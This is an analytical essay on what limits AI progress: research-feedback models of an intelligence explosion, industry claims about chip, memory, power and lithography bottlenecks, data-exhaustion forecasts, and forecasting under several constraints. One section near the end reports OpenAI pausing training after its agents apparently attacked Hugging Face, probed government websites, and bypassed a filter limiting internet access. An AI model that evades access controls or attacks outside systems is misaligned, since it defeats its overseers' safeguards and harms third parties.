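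Cunningham and colleagues cite Epoch AI's estimate that final training runs took about a tenth of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024. If experiments took the rest, they used about nine times as much compute as the final runs, instead of a third as much. Using the wrong ratio would not affect σ if the true ratio had stayed the same, because the error would only change the constant in the equation, but nobody outside the companies knows whether it did.

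The other data are rough too. The headcounts include operations and product staff, some of the wages come from job postings, and Whitfill and Wu partly guessed which chips each company used. They also treat all researchers as equally able, which leaves out the gains in ability that Davidson considers important.

### What acceleration requires

Even if labour can replace compute, progress accelerates only if AI research labour grows fast enough to outweigh the growing difficulty of finding ideas. Researchers summarise this with the return to research effort:

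r = λ/β

λ measures how much extra research effort speeds up progress, and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. In Whitfill and Wu's model, acceleration requires r to be above 1 if σ is above 1. If σ equals 1, r multiplied by the weight of labour must exceed 1. If σ is below 1, fixed compute puts a ceiling on research effort, and progress can accelerate only if ideas get easier to find. A constant number of human researchers could then also cause an explosion, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

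Chan and colleagues use estimates of r by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill. The central estimates for three fields of AI lie between 1.2 and 1.9, but in two of the fields the 90 percent interval includes values below 1. Using the average values of λ (1.40) and β (1.01), Chan and colleagues calculate that each doubling of software quality would take 76 percent as long as the one before. If the first doubling took 4.5 months, progress would be ten times as fast after about 17 months.

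The result depends on λ and β separately as well as on their ratio. A λ of 1.40 means that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the pace of progress, although researchers often duplicate one another's work. If λ and β were both half as large, r would stay the same, but the tenfold acceleration would take about 32 months.

At ten times the current pace, a year's progress would take about five weeks. A single training run can take three months or more, so developers would have to make much of that progress by improving existing models or by training new ones much faster. Chan and colleagues mention both possibilities but do not know how much either can achieve.

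The 17-month figure also leaves out any shortage of compute or data. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that salaries make up roughly a third of the cost of developing a model. If labour has a weight of one third and σ is 1, the effective return is a third of r, or 0.4 to 0.6, and progress does not accelerate. Ho and Whitfill made a similar correction and also got values below 1.

However, this correction is too severe if Davidson is right about experiments. If doubling algorithmic efficiency lets a developer run twice as many AI researchers and twice as many useful experiments on the same chips, both inputs double. Research effort then doubles whatever the value of σ, and acceleration again requires only that r be above 1. This assumes that the same improvements help with both experiments and running AI researchers. On that assumption, σ matters less than whether useful experiments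 have to grow along with the largest training runs.

Chan and colleagues call the evidence mixed and want more data. They warn that r may be overestimated because the data come from years when training compute grew rapidly, which may have made some of the software improvements possible. Their study is not fully independent of the others discussed here, since Davidson is a co-author, and Whitfill worked on three of the other analyses.

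### How close AI research is to sustaining its own acceleration

Cunningham and colleagues avoid having to know σ by asking how strongly AI research responds to better AI today. Their September 2026 model keeps experiment, inference and training compute separate from one another and from labour and data. They define self-sustaining acceleration as progress in AI capabilities that speeds up without any growth in human labour, compute or other outside inputs. It requires

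return to research × response of research effort to capability × response of capability to algorithmic efficiency > 1

Each response is an elasticity, the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by 1 percent. The first term is estimated by dividing the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency by that of research effort. Both efficiency and effort are assumed to grow about threefold a year, which gives a return of 1.

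They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests. A rise of one point takes roughly 15 percent more algorithmic efficiency. With a return to research of 1, the improved model must therefore raise research effort by at least 15 percent to produce the next point.

Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when studies had found no clear gain from AI in engineering work. Anthropic's engineers later said in a survey that Claude made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is 9 percent per point, compounded. Reaching the threshold of 15 percent would require a more than ninefold gain.

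Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is probably too high. A METR survey of technical workers found gains of 1.4- to 2-fold, which would be only 2 to 4 percent per point. Engineers who write code faster may still have to wait for experiments, so research output probably rises by less than their productivity. However, the 9 percent figure is an average since early 2025, and recent models may contribute more per point than earlier ones.

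The threshold is as uncertain as the productivity gain. Cunningham and colleagues list estimates of algorithmic progress from 1.5-fold to 10-fold a year, depending on the method and how much of the development process it covers. If efficiency grew tenfold a year and nothing else changed, the threshold would fall to about 7 percent, so 9 percent would be enough. At 1.5-fold, the threshold would rise to about 42 percent. The conclusion that acceleration is not yet self-sustaining is therefore tentative.

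Their model also allows a check without surveys. If developers divide their budgets efficiently, the response of research effort to capability equals the share of research spending that goes to running AI researchers, multiplied by a number that measures how well capability can replace extra copies. Cunningham and colleagues put this number at 0.15 to 0.3, based on the exchange rates between training and inference. At 0.3, running AI researchers would have to take just over half of all research spending to reach the threshold, while at 0.15, even spending the whole research budget on them would fall slightly short. No developer publishes this share, but it was probably small until recently.

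An experiment by METR suggests that compute is not always the bottleneck in AI research. AI agents tried to speed up the training of a small language model, and METR counted the cost of both their reasoning and their experiments. The agents found cheap improvements at first, but made little further progress after spending a few thousand dollars per run. Human contributors kept finding improvements at an estimated cost of $2,500 for each 1 percent gain in speed. More money would have bought the agents more experiments, so they seem to have run out of good ideas. But the comparison uses only one agent run.

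Progress could also stop if training compute stayed fixed, even if researchers could run plenty of experiments. Cunningham and colleagues cite evidence that algorithms have improved faster for large training runs than for small ones, by about 2.5-fold a year compared with 1.5-fold. If the best new algorithms help only in ever larger runs, a developer whose compute stayed fixed could not benefit from them. But researchers may have found such algorithms because they expected compute to grow. If it stopped growing, they might look for methods that make better use of small runs.

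### Efficiency and capability

Many weak researchers may not be able to do what one excellent researcher can, so it matters whether better AI means more AI researchers or more capable ones. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) distinguishes capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, from efficiency, the amount of work it does on those tasks per unit of compute.

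Efficiency and capability both have to improve quickly enough for progress to keep accelerating. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need people limit overall progress. At Tadepalli's baseline elasticity of substitution between tasks (σ = 0.61), unlimited AI labour on half of all tasks would make research about 6 times as productive, and on 90 percent of tasks about 370 times. If only capability improves, a fixed stock of compute is spread over more and more tasks, and the amount of AI labour does not grow.

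Tadepalli measures capability by the length of tasks that AI can complete, using METR's data. Since 2023, this length has doubled every 131 days, and he estimates that each doubling automates about 60 percent of the work that still needs people. After he removes the growth that came from more compute, capability improves about three and a half times as fast as acceleration requires. Efficiency grows about 2.5-fold a year while research labour grows about 2.4-fold, which gives a return of 1.07, barely above the threshold of 1 for acceleration.

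The return on efficiency depends heavily on the choice of estimate. Tadepalli combines four estimates, and the one closest to what he needs for his model is the falling cost of running models that reach a fixed score on difficult science questions. That estimate alone would give a return of about 1.4. The lowest estimate counts only algorithmic improvements that work equally well at every scale, and would give about 0.1. When Tadepalli draws all the uncertain inputs at random, both conditions hold in 49 percent of cases. He warns that this figure is not the probability of an intelligence explosion. Efficiency has the lower return in 80 percent of cases.

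The only compute in the model is the inference compute that runs AI researchers. Tadepalli says the model leaves out experiment compute, which he considers one of the largest potential bottlenecks. If experiments were also essential, an explosion would require another condition, so the share of cases with an explosion could only stay the same or fall.

In his results, learning the exact value of σ would remove only 2 percent of the uncertainty about an explosion, compared with 45 percent for the rate of efficiency progress. But his σ describes how easily one research task replaces another, so the 2 percent figure does not show that labour's ability to replace experiments is unimportant.

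### Experiments that could settle the question

Ho and Whitfill argue that we can learn little more from the existing data and that researchers should run experiments. One proposal is to give researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and compare how much they improve an algorithm. Cunningham and colleagues suggest randomly varying both compute and labour. This would be expensive with human teams but cheaper with AI systems as the researchers, because a developer can change their number at will.

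The cheapest proposed way to estimate σ, the elasticity of substitution between researchers and compute, is to survey research managers. They would estimate how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or twice as much of both. Their answers would have to be very accurate, though, because σ has little effect on output when one input merely doubles.

Larger differences would be more informative, so an experiment should compare teams whose ratios of labour to compute differ at least tenfold. Even that experiment would measure σ only within that range, and AI researchers could soon increase the ratio much further.

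Another test could show whether experiments must grow with the largest training runs to stay useful. Researchers would train models with many different algorithms at several scales and find the smallest scale that reliably predicts which algorithms work best in large runs. If that scale stays the same as the largest runs grow, a fixed stock of chips can keep producing useful results, as in Whitfill and Wu's first version. If it has to grow in proportion to the largest runs, their second version is closer to the truth. AI researchers might also learn to extrapolate from smaller and smaller experiments, in which case computing power would limit research less over time.

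Ho and Whitfill acknowledge that testing algorithms at the largest scale takes as much compute as a frontier training run, so only a few companies could do it. Those companies could improve the existing estimates more easily by publishing how much compute they use each year for experiments and for final training runs. These figures would replace the constant ratio in Whitfill and Wu's data.

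## Why the bottleneck moves and how forecasts fail

A shortage gives companies a reason to make more of the scarce input or use less of it, so a binding constraint rarely lasts. Forecasters who extend today's shortage far into the future ignore these responses. They also have to know which input is scarce now, and industry leaders have often disagreed about that.

### The bottlenecks people named from 2022 to 2026

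In October 2022, Pablo Villalobos and colleagues warned in *Will we run out of data?* that developers would soon use up high-quality text. Attention then turned to hardware. In the March 2026 interview with Patel, the host recalled that the bottleneck had been CoWoS (TSMC's method of packaging logic and memory together) "a couple years ago" and power in 2025. His account fits Epoch AI's August 2024 study, which identified packaging and high-bandwidth memory as the limits on chip production at the time and projected that power would bind first by 2030.

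In 2026, people named many bottlenecks. In January, Michael Intrator, who runs the chip-rental company CoreWeave, pointed to the difficulty of finding electricians and plumbers, according to Digital Watch's *Building AI for the Long Term* (2026). In February, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, called memory a "choke point" that held up new services and research, Money.bg reports.

Three more answers followed within eleven days in March. Patel named chip production, particularly the lack of factory space. Converge Digest's *Optica Executive Forum* (2026) reported that Richard Ho, OpenAI's head of hardware, had stressed the connections between chips. Lightcap, Ho's colleague, then said that memory had replaced power as the bottleneck. But Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI’s Lightcap Sees Memory Shortage as Bottleneck Risk for AI* (2026) reports that he also listed American energy supplies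 as a potential bottleneck. Ho and Lightcap do not necessarily disagree, since Ho was discussing how well large systems run and Lightcap was discussing how many OpenAI can build.

Memory was still a common answer in July, when Chuang (2026) named it in *Compute is no longer the AI bottleneck*, a column for the trade newspaper DIGITIMES. By autumn, people were naming power again. Asianet Newsable's *Elon Musk Eyes SpaceX-Tesla Merger, Huang Pitches ‘Financeable’ Chips* collects three answers from one week in October. Elon Musk said power and cooling limited AI more than chips did, Nvidia's chief executive Jensen Huang said capital was scarce, and Mark Zuckerberg said only a shortage of computing capacity held back Meta's AI assistant.

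On 1 November, the investor Chamath Palihapitiya called power "THE binding constraint", according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Chamath says power is the real bottleneck in AI, not chips* (2026). Later that month, Jack Hogan of the technology supplier SHI named power, cooling and networking as the limits on edge inference, which runs models close to their users (Anthony, *Edge inference hits power and cooling limits, not GPU supply*, 2026). But OpenAI's Sam Altman was still talking about a "memory supply shortage", according to GamesRadar+'s *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman insists everyone should "be able to buy a lot of RAM for their own computer"*.

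People disagree even about past bottlenecks. In Asianet Newsable's *BE, VRT, VST And Other Power Stocks Rally*, Huang lists wafers and packaging first, then high-bandwidth memory and optical connections. He leaves power out of this sequence and names it separately as a growing problem, whereas Lightcap remembers it as the main bottleneck before memory. Nvidia buys wafers, packaging and memory, while its customers must find electricity, so each man may be describing what his own company had trouble getting. Zuckerberg's answer is compatible with all the others, because a shortage anywhere in the chain reduces computing capacity.

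The list is therefore weak evidence that the actual constraint changed every few months. It does support a rough sequence: packaging in 2023 and 2024, power in 2025, and memory in 2026, with power either returning as a constraint in late 2026 or remaining one since 2025.

### How relief exposes the next limit

A shortage first raises prices or waiting times. Buyers then redesign their systems or move to places where the input is easier to get, and suppliers invest if they expect high prices to last. By the time the new supply arrives, total capacity has grown, and another input may have become scarce.

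Buyers respond to a bottleneck by finding substitutes, as they have with electricity. The most efficient gas-fired plants use combined-cycle turbines, which only three companies make. Developers that could not get them turned to converted aircraft engines, ship engines, fuel cells, and solar panels with batteries. Patel counts 16 manufacturers of gas-fired generating equipment alone. He expects about half of new data-centre capacity to have its own off-grid power supply by the end of the decade.

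Such equipment can cost $3,500 per kilowatt, compared with $1,500 for a combined-cycle plant. But electricity is a small part of the cost of computing. Patel estimates that doubling the price of power would raise the cost of running an H100 from $1.40 to $1.50 an hour, about 7 percent.

Packaging is one example of how suppliers respond to a bottleneck. The Business Times' *Nvidia CEO Huang pitches Europe to adopt AI in all industries* (2026) reports that Amkor, a packaging company, will help Nvidia quadruple available capacity by the end of 2028. Three other companies will supply more substrates, the bases on which chips are mounted. Nvidia also says that a new prefabricated unit will cut installation time at smaller sites from six months to 14 days. Sites that install chips faster will need electricity sooner, which makes power supply a more urgent problem.

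Shortages used to ease more quickly because AI companies could take over factory capacity that had served phones and personal computers. Patel says this is no longer possible, since Nvidia is already the largest customer of both TSMC and the memory manufacturer SK Hynix. He overstates the point, because he also expects falling phone sales to free memory for AI. But the capacity left to take over does shrink as AI uses more of the industry's output.

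Suppliers' doubts about demand also slow the response. Patel says that each company in the chain tends to plan for less than its customers want. Suppose a developer wants 100 units and each of four successive suppliers plans for 90 percent of what the company before it planned. The last supplier then plans for only about 66 units. If that supplier makes the machines with the longest lead time, the developer may not discover the gap for years.

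Google seems to have had this problem with its own AI chips. In the third quarter of 2025, it repeatedly asked TSMC for more production, largely to supply Anthropic. Demand for Google's own models then jumped, and when it asked again, TSMC could offer only about 5 to 10 percent more for 2026. Patel says he pieced this together from supply-chain data. If he is right, Google was short of chips in 2026 partly because of orders it had not placed in 2025.

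Suppliers can also build too much. Duprey (2026) reports in *Sam Altman Just Delivered a Warning to Investors* that Altman warned on 16 November 2026 that many of them were planning around the same few buyers. According to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI chief cools chipmakers’ inflated expectations*, he also noted that data centres can open only so quickly. There was no sign of a glut yet. Micron had already sold more than 75 percent of its output for fiscal 2027, and Coherent, which makes optical components, had filled nearly all of its capacity for that year. But if several suppliers are counting on the same orders, demand could be the constraint at the end of this round of investment.

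Money may run short before then. Huang told CNBC that companies renting out AI chips lacked the capital to meet extraordinary demand, though he expected them to find the money, according to Mediafax's *Cererea pentru inteligență artificială a explodat, dar banii și energia nu ajung*. CoreWeave paid $846 million in interest in the third quarter of 2026. Epoch AI had earlier concluded that finance was unlikely to hold back frontier compute. That may therefore be true of the leading developers but not of some of the companies that build for them.

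### Lead times grow with scale

Larger expansions require building further back in the supply chain. In a 2025 essay, Epoch AI estimated how long a developer must wait at each scale of investment.

| What limits the expansion | Developer's investment in compute | Lead time |
|---|---:|---:|
| Renting chips | Under $30 million | About 0 |
| Buying chips | $30 million to $1 billion | 6 months |
| Building a data centre | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
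| Building a very large data centre or power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
| Upgrading a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| Building an advanced chip factory | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

Data centre timelines vary widely. xAI built the first phase of Colossus in 122 days, while Meta's Hyperion site has a lead time of four to five years.

Epoch AI's best guess is that each tenfold increase in scale adds about a year to the lead time, although elsewhere in the essay it gives eight months. The table supports both figures. The lead time rises by about eight months per tenfold increase from buying chips to upgrading a factory, and by about 15 months from buying chips to building a new factory.

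Epoch AI expects longer lead times to slow investment because investors prefer to pay for one expansion and see what it earns before deciding on the next. OpenAI had about $15 billion worth of compute in 2025, and the amount was growing 2.2-fold a year. At that rate, it would reach $1 trillion around 2030. With longer lead times, Epoch AI expects it to reach that level around 2035.

OpenAI's plans do not show such a slowdown so far. Huang said in August 2026 that OpenAI had committed to 12 GW of computing infrastructure by 2030, according to Fakti.bg. At Patel's estimate of $50 billion per gigawatt, that would cost $600 billion, a level the original trend would reach in early 2030. OpenAI has not built most of this infrastructure yet and may fall behind schedule. But it signed contracts before it knew what its earlier spending would earn, which Epoch AI expected investors to avoid.

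### The forecast that text would run out

Villalobos and colleagues compared the growth of training sets with the stock of text and images on the internet. In 2022, they concluded that high-quality text, such as books and scientific papers, would probably run out before 2026. They expected lower-quality text to run out between 2030 and 2050, and images between 2030 and 2060.

The 2024 revision of the forecast predicted that training sets would be as large as the entire stock of public human-written text between 2026 and 2032, or slightly earlier if developers trained small models on extra data. The first forecast had misjudged which text was good enough for training. Researchers had since found that carefully filtered web pages could be about as useful as books and articles, and that models could learn from the same text several times.

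The revised date is not very sensitive to the size of the stock. If training compute grows fourfold a year and developers follow the Chinchilla rule, the amount of data they need doubles each year. A stock S times as large then lasts only

log₂(S) years longer

Ten times as much text would therefore delay exhaustion by only 3.3 years. Epoch AI expected the text on the indexed web to grow by 50 percent by 2030, which would add seven months. Images, audio and video might triple the available data and add about 19 months.

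The 2024 paper estimated the usable stock at roughly 300 trillion tokens. Meta trained Llama 3 on about 15 trillion that year. If the largest training sets double every year, they will reach 60 trillion tokens in 2026 and 300 trillion in 2028, so it is too early to judge the revised forecast.

Both versions said that progress might slow when the text runs out unless developers found new sources of data or used data more efficiently. People who quoted the dates often left out that condition, which developers have since partly met. They generate synthetic data and train with reinforcement learning, which needs checkable problems more than extra text. They also use inference scaling, which needs no new training data.

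Claude's rising scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index show that models have kept improving during the years when, according to the 2022 forecast, good text would run out. Text may still matter, since models might have improved faster with more of it. But we can no longer treat a forecast of when human text will run out as a forecast of when AI capabilities will stop improving, if we ever could.

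Reinforcement learning has its own data shortage, of good problems and realistic environments for agents to practise in. The host of the Patel interview says that developers buy these environments from many suppliers to avoid depending on one. No one has published an estimate of the stock of good problems comparable to the estimates for text, and one would be hard to make because people and models can keep writing new problems.

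### How "power first" has fared

In 2024, Epoch AI predicted that power would be the first constraint to bind. The prediction relied on a central estimate that American data-centre capacity would grow by roughly 8 GW a year until 2030. In March 2026, Patel expected the United States to add about 20 GW that year. If he was even roughly right, Epoch AI's estimate of supply was much too low.

Epoch AI had called that estimate "arguably conservative" and noted that a developer willing to pay for new power stations could get far more electricity by planning three to five years ahead. Its central estimate did not include this option, which on-site generators have made easier than expected.

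Patel argues that power will be hard to expand but won't be the main limit. Besides on-site generation, he points to spare capacity on the existing grid, which utilities have built to meet demand on the hottest days of the year. He estimates that about 20 percent of a grid of roughly one terawatt, or 200 GW, could serve data centres if batteries and reserve plants covered those peaks. He concedes that regulation makes this hard.

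Patel also calls labour a "humongous constraint". Up to about 5,000 people worked on OpenAI's 1.2 GW site in Abilene, according to the interview's host. At that ratio, building 100 GW at once would take more than 400,000 workers, and the US has about 800,000 electricians. Patel expects builders to reduce the number of workers needed by assembling larger sections of data centres in factories, mostly in Asia.

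Power projects still run late. Asianet Newsable reports that in October 2026, Musk described delays of 12 to 18 months for some gas-turbine parts, and Huang attributed delays to construction, generator deliveries and grid connections. President Trump wanted large new data centres to generate their own electricity. Such a rule would shorten the wait for grid connections but lengthen the wait for turbines.

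Permission to build has also become harder to get. Voters approved about 40 measures restricting or banning new data centres in the midterm elections of November 2026, according to The Standard's *OpenAI's Altman acknowledges public anger over data centers*. The technology analyst Dan Ives estimates that 10 percent of the 800 to 1,000 data centres planned in the United States will not be built. That loss would be serious for the companies affected but small compared with the growth in total capacity.

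SpaceX's plans show why a company may need to buy more power than its servers draw. It wants to add about 20 GW of power and cooling to support 13 GW of computing by the end of 2027. By Patel's rules of thumb, losses and cooling add 20 to 30 percent to what the servers draw, and turbines run at about 90 percent of their rated output. If the 20 GW is rated capacity, SpaceX needs 17 to 19 GW of it, leaving little to spare.

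Epoch AI was therefore right that power would be a serious problem, but too pessimistic about how much developers could get. Its ranking of power ahead of chips cannot be tested before 2030. Patel's view does not directly contradict that ranking, because he is discussing the industry's total capacity, which companies can spread over hundreds of sites more easily than they can spread a single training run. Epoch AI and Patel also use different time frames. Patel said in March that energy would stop being a big bottleneck in a couple of years, and in October Huang expected power to remain one for about the same time.

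### Lithography machines as the next limit

Patel expects the main constraint to move to the Dutch company ASML by 2028 or 2029. ASML is the only maker of extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which use light to print the finest patterns on silicon wafers.

He starts with the wafers needed for a gigawatt of Nvidia's Rubin chips. These are about 55,000 wafers of the most advanced logic, 6,000 of older logic and 170,000 of memory. Each advanced logic wafer passes through an EUV machine about 20 times:

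55,000 × 20 = 1.1 million exposures

The other wafers need about five exposures each on average, which brings the total to roughly 2 million. A machine handles about 75 wafers an hour and runs 90 percent of the time, so in a year it makes

75 × 24 × 365 × 0.9 ≈ 590,000 exposures

A gigawatt of chips per year therefore takes 2,000,000/590,000, or about 3.4 machines, which Patel rounds to 3.5. There are 250 to 300 machines in use. ASML makes about 70 a year, and Patel expects this to rise to 80 in 2027 and about 100 in 2030. The total would then be about 700, enough for

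700/3.5 = 200 GW of AI chips a year

Altman wants 52 GW a year by the end of the decade, which would take about a quarter of the lithography machines. Musk wants 100 GW a year. If Anthropic and Google each want as much as Altman, as Patel suggests, the four together would need 256 GW a year. These figures are ambitions rather than orders, so lithography will be the bottleneck only if much of that demand materialises and the companies can pay.

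If the supply of ASML's lithography machines does become the binding constraint, an extra machine will be worth far more than its market price. The three and a half machines needed for a gigawatt of data-centre capacity cost about $1.2 billion, while the capacity itself costs $50 billion. Buyers could pay several times the current price, but ASML has never raised prices by more than its machines have improved. It also couldn't expand production quickly, because its supply chain includes more than 10,000 companies, and Patel guesses that fewer than a thousand people at Zeiss make the optics.

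To keep the calculation simple, Patel assumes that all the machines make AI chips. This assumption is the most likely to fail, because phones, personal computers and ordinary processors also require these machines. He also ignores speed improvements, although newer machines are much faster than older ones. The table shows how much these assumptions matter.

| Assumption | AI chips per year by 2030 |
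|---|---:|
| Patel's calculation | 200 GW |
| Only machines in use before 2030 | 170 GW |
| Half of the exposures go to other products | 100 GW |
| Machines are 50 percent faster on average | 300 GW |
| Half go to other products and machines are 50 percent faster | 150 GW |

New designs could also reduce the number of exposures. Manufacturers hope to stack memory cells by the end of the decade or soon after, which would store much more data per exposure. Memory and older logic account for 45 percent of the exposures in the calculation. Halving those exposures would raise the ceiling from 200 to about 260 GW.

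Chipmakers could also return to older factories that do not use EUV. Patel doubts this would help much, because older chips lose a lot of time moving data between one another. He points out that Nvidia's Blackwell chips can be about 20 times as fast as the previous generation at some kinds of inference. But both generations use the same manufacturing process, so much of that gain came from better design, and some of those designs would also work in older factories.

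Even the lowest figure in the table is about five times the 20 GW that Patel expected the United States to add in 2026. Each gigawatt of chips will probably also perform more computation in 2030 than it does now. Lithography may limit growth late in the decade, but it allows a great deal of growth before then.

### OpenAI's pauses in 2026

In August and September 2026, OpenAI stopped some of its training because it had found that its own agents were probably responsible for a July attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The decision was unrelated to chips, power or data. *Path to Astra* (September 2026) reports that OpenAI paused part of its reinforcement learning for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August.

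On 20 September, an agent in another training run bypassed a filter meant to limit its internet access. OpenAI stopped the run and then paused other training, evaluation and inference with tools for its most capable models, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*. The Associated Press linked the pause to earlier incidents in which agents had probed American government websites. OpenAI said it would resume training only when it was confident in its additional safeguards.

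During a pause, more chips would not help the runs it covers. The binding constraint is the developer's ability to show that its safeguards work, which takes time because researchers must find the fault, fix it and test the repair. None of the four ceilings in Epoch AI's 2024 study covers this kind of limit.

A short pause in training reduces later compute only slightly. If training compute grows fourfold a year, a two-week delay leaves it about 5 percent lower at any later date than it would have been, and a three-month delay leaves it about 30 percent lower. Both effects are small compared with the uncertainty about power or chips in 2030. But a pause has no fixed end, and one serious incident could lead several developers to stop training at the same time, or a government to halt it.

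### Forecasting with several constraints

A sounder forecast starts with one outcome and estimates a yearly ceiling for every input that might limit it. The example below does this for the gigawatts of AI capacity that the whole industry can add each year. The memory and power figures are invented. The lithography figures are calculated from Patel's numbers, but include only machines in use at the start of the year, half of which are assumed to make AI chips.

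| Year | Memory | Power | Lithography | Capacity added | What binds |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---|
| 2026 | 20 | 25 | 39 | 20 | Memory |
| 2027 | 24 | 35 | 49 | 24 | Memory |
| 2028 | 60 | 49 | 61 | 49 | Power |
| 2029 | 90 | 69 | 73 | 69 | Power |
| 2030 | 120 | 96 | 86 | 86 | Lithography |

New memory factories open in 2028 and more than double the supply. A forecaster who correctly identified memory as the bottleneck in 2026 and extended its 20 percent annual growth would expect 41 GW in 2030, less than half the actual figure. One who saw capacity double in 2028 and extended that growth would expect about 200 GW, more than twice the actual figure.

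Lead times are uncertain, and errors in them matter most in the near term, so a forecast can be badly wrong about one year and still be right about a later one. If the memory factories open a year late, capacity is 20 GW lower in 2028 and 9 GW lower in 2029, but unchanged in 2030, when lithography is the binding constraint either way.

The forecaster should also give each ceiling a range, then repeatedly draw values from those ranges and find the lowest ceiling each time. Ceilings that depend on the same investment should move together in these draws. The calculation can include pauses and local bans as a chance each year that some capacity is late or goes unused.

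Developers can overcome some supply limits by paying more. If they can get more electricity by accepting a 7 percent rise in the cost of computing, a forecast should include that option. But buyers cannot get many more EUV machines within a few years at any price. Treating both supplies as fixed would overstate how much electricity limits AI progress.

Gigawatts of capacity, the size of the largest training run, and the number of tokens served each need their own set of ceilings. If a forecaster combines these outcomes into one index of progress, a shortage that affects only one of them will seem to slow them all.

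### When naming one bottleneck is enough

Over a short period, a forecaster may not need any of this. Capacity that will arrive within the lead time is already on order, and companies have little time to redesign their systems. A single constraint usually binds when, as here, supplies are nearly fixed and inputs are hard to replace.

In the example, saying that memory is the bottleneck in 2026 and 2027 is correct, and it helps buyers decide what to reserve first and manufacturers decide where to invest. Lightcap drew this kind of practical conclusion in March 2026 when, according to Liberty Times, he said that OpenAI was looking for more suppliers and spreading its data centres over more places.

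The claim is even more useful if it includes the size of the gain. With unlimited memory, the industry in the example could add 25 GW in 2026 instead of 20, and 35 GW in 2027 instead of 24, before power became the limit.

Confidence in a forecast should fall sharply once it extends beyond the time needed to build new supply. Chey Tae-won, who has a commercial interest as chairman of the parent group of memory maker SK Hynix, expects the memory shortage to last until about 2030, with wafer supply more than 20 percent below demand. A memory factory takes about two years to build, so his forecast depends on factories nobody has started and demand nobody can yet measure.
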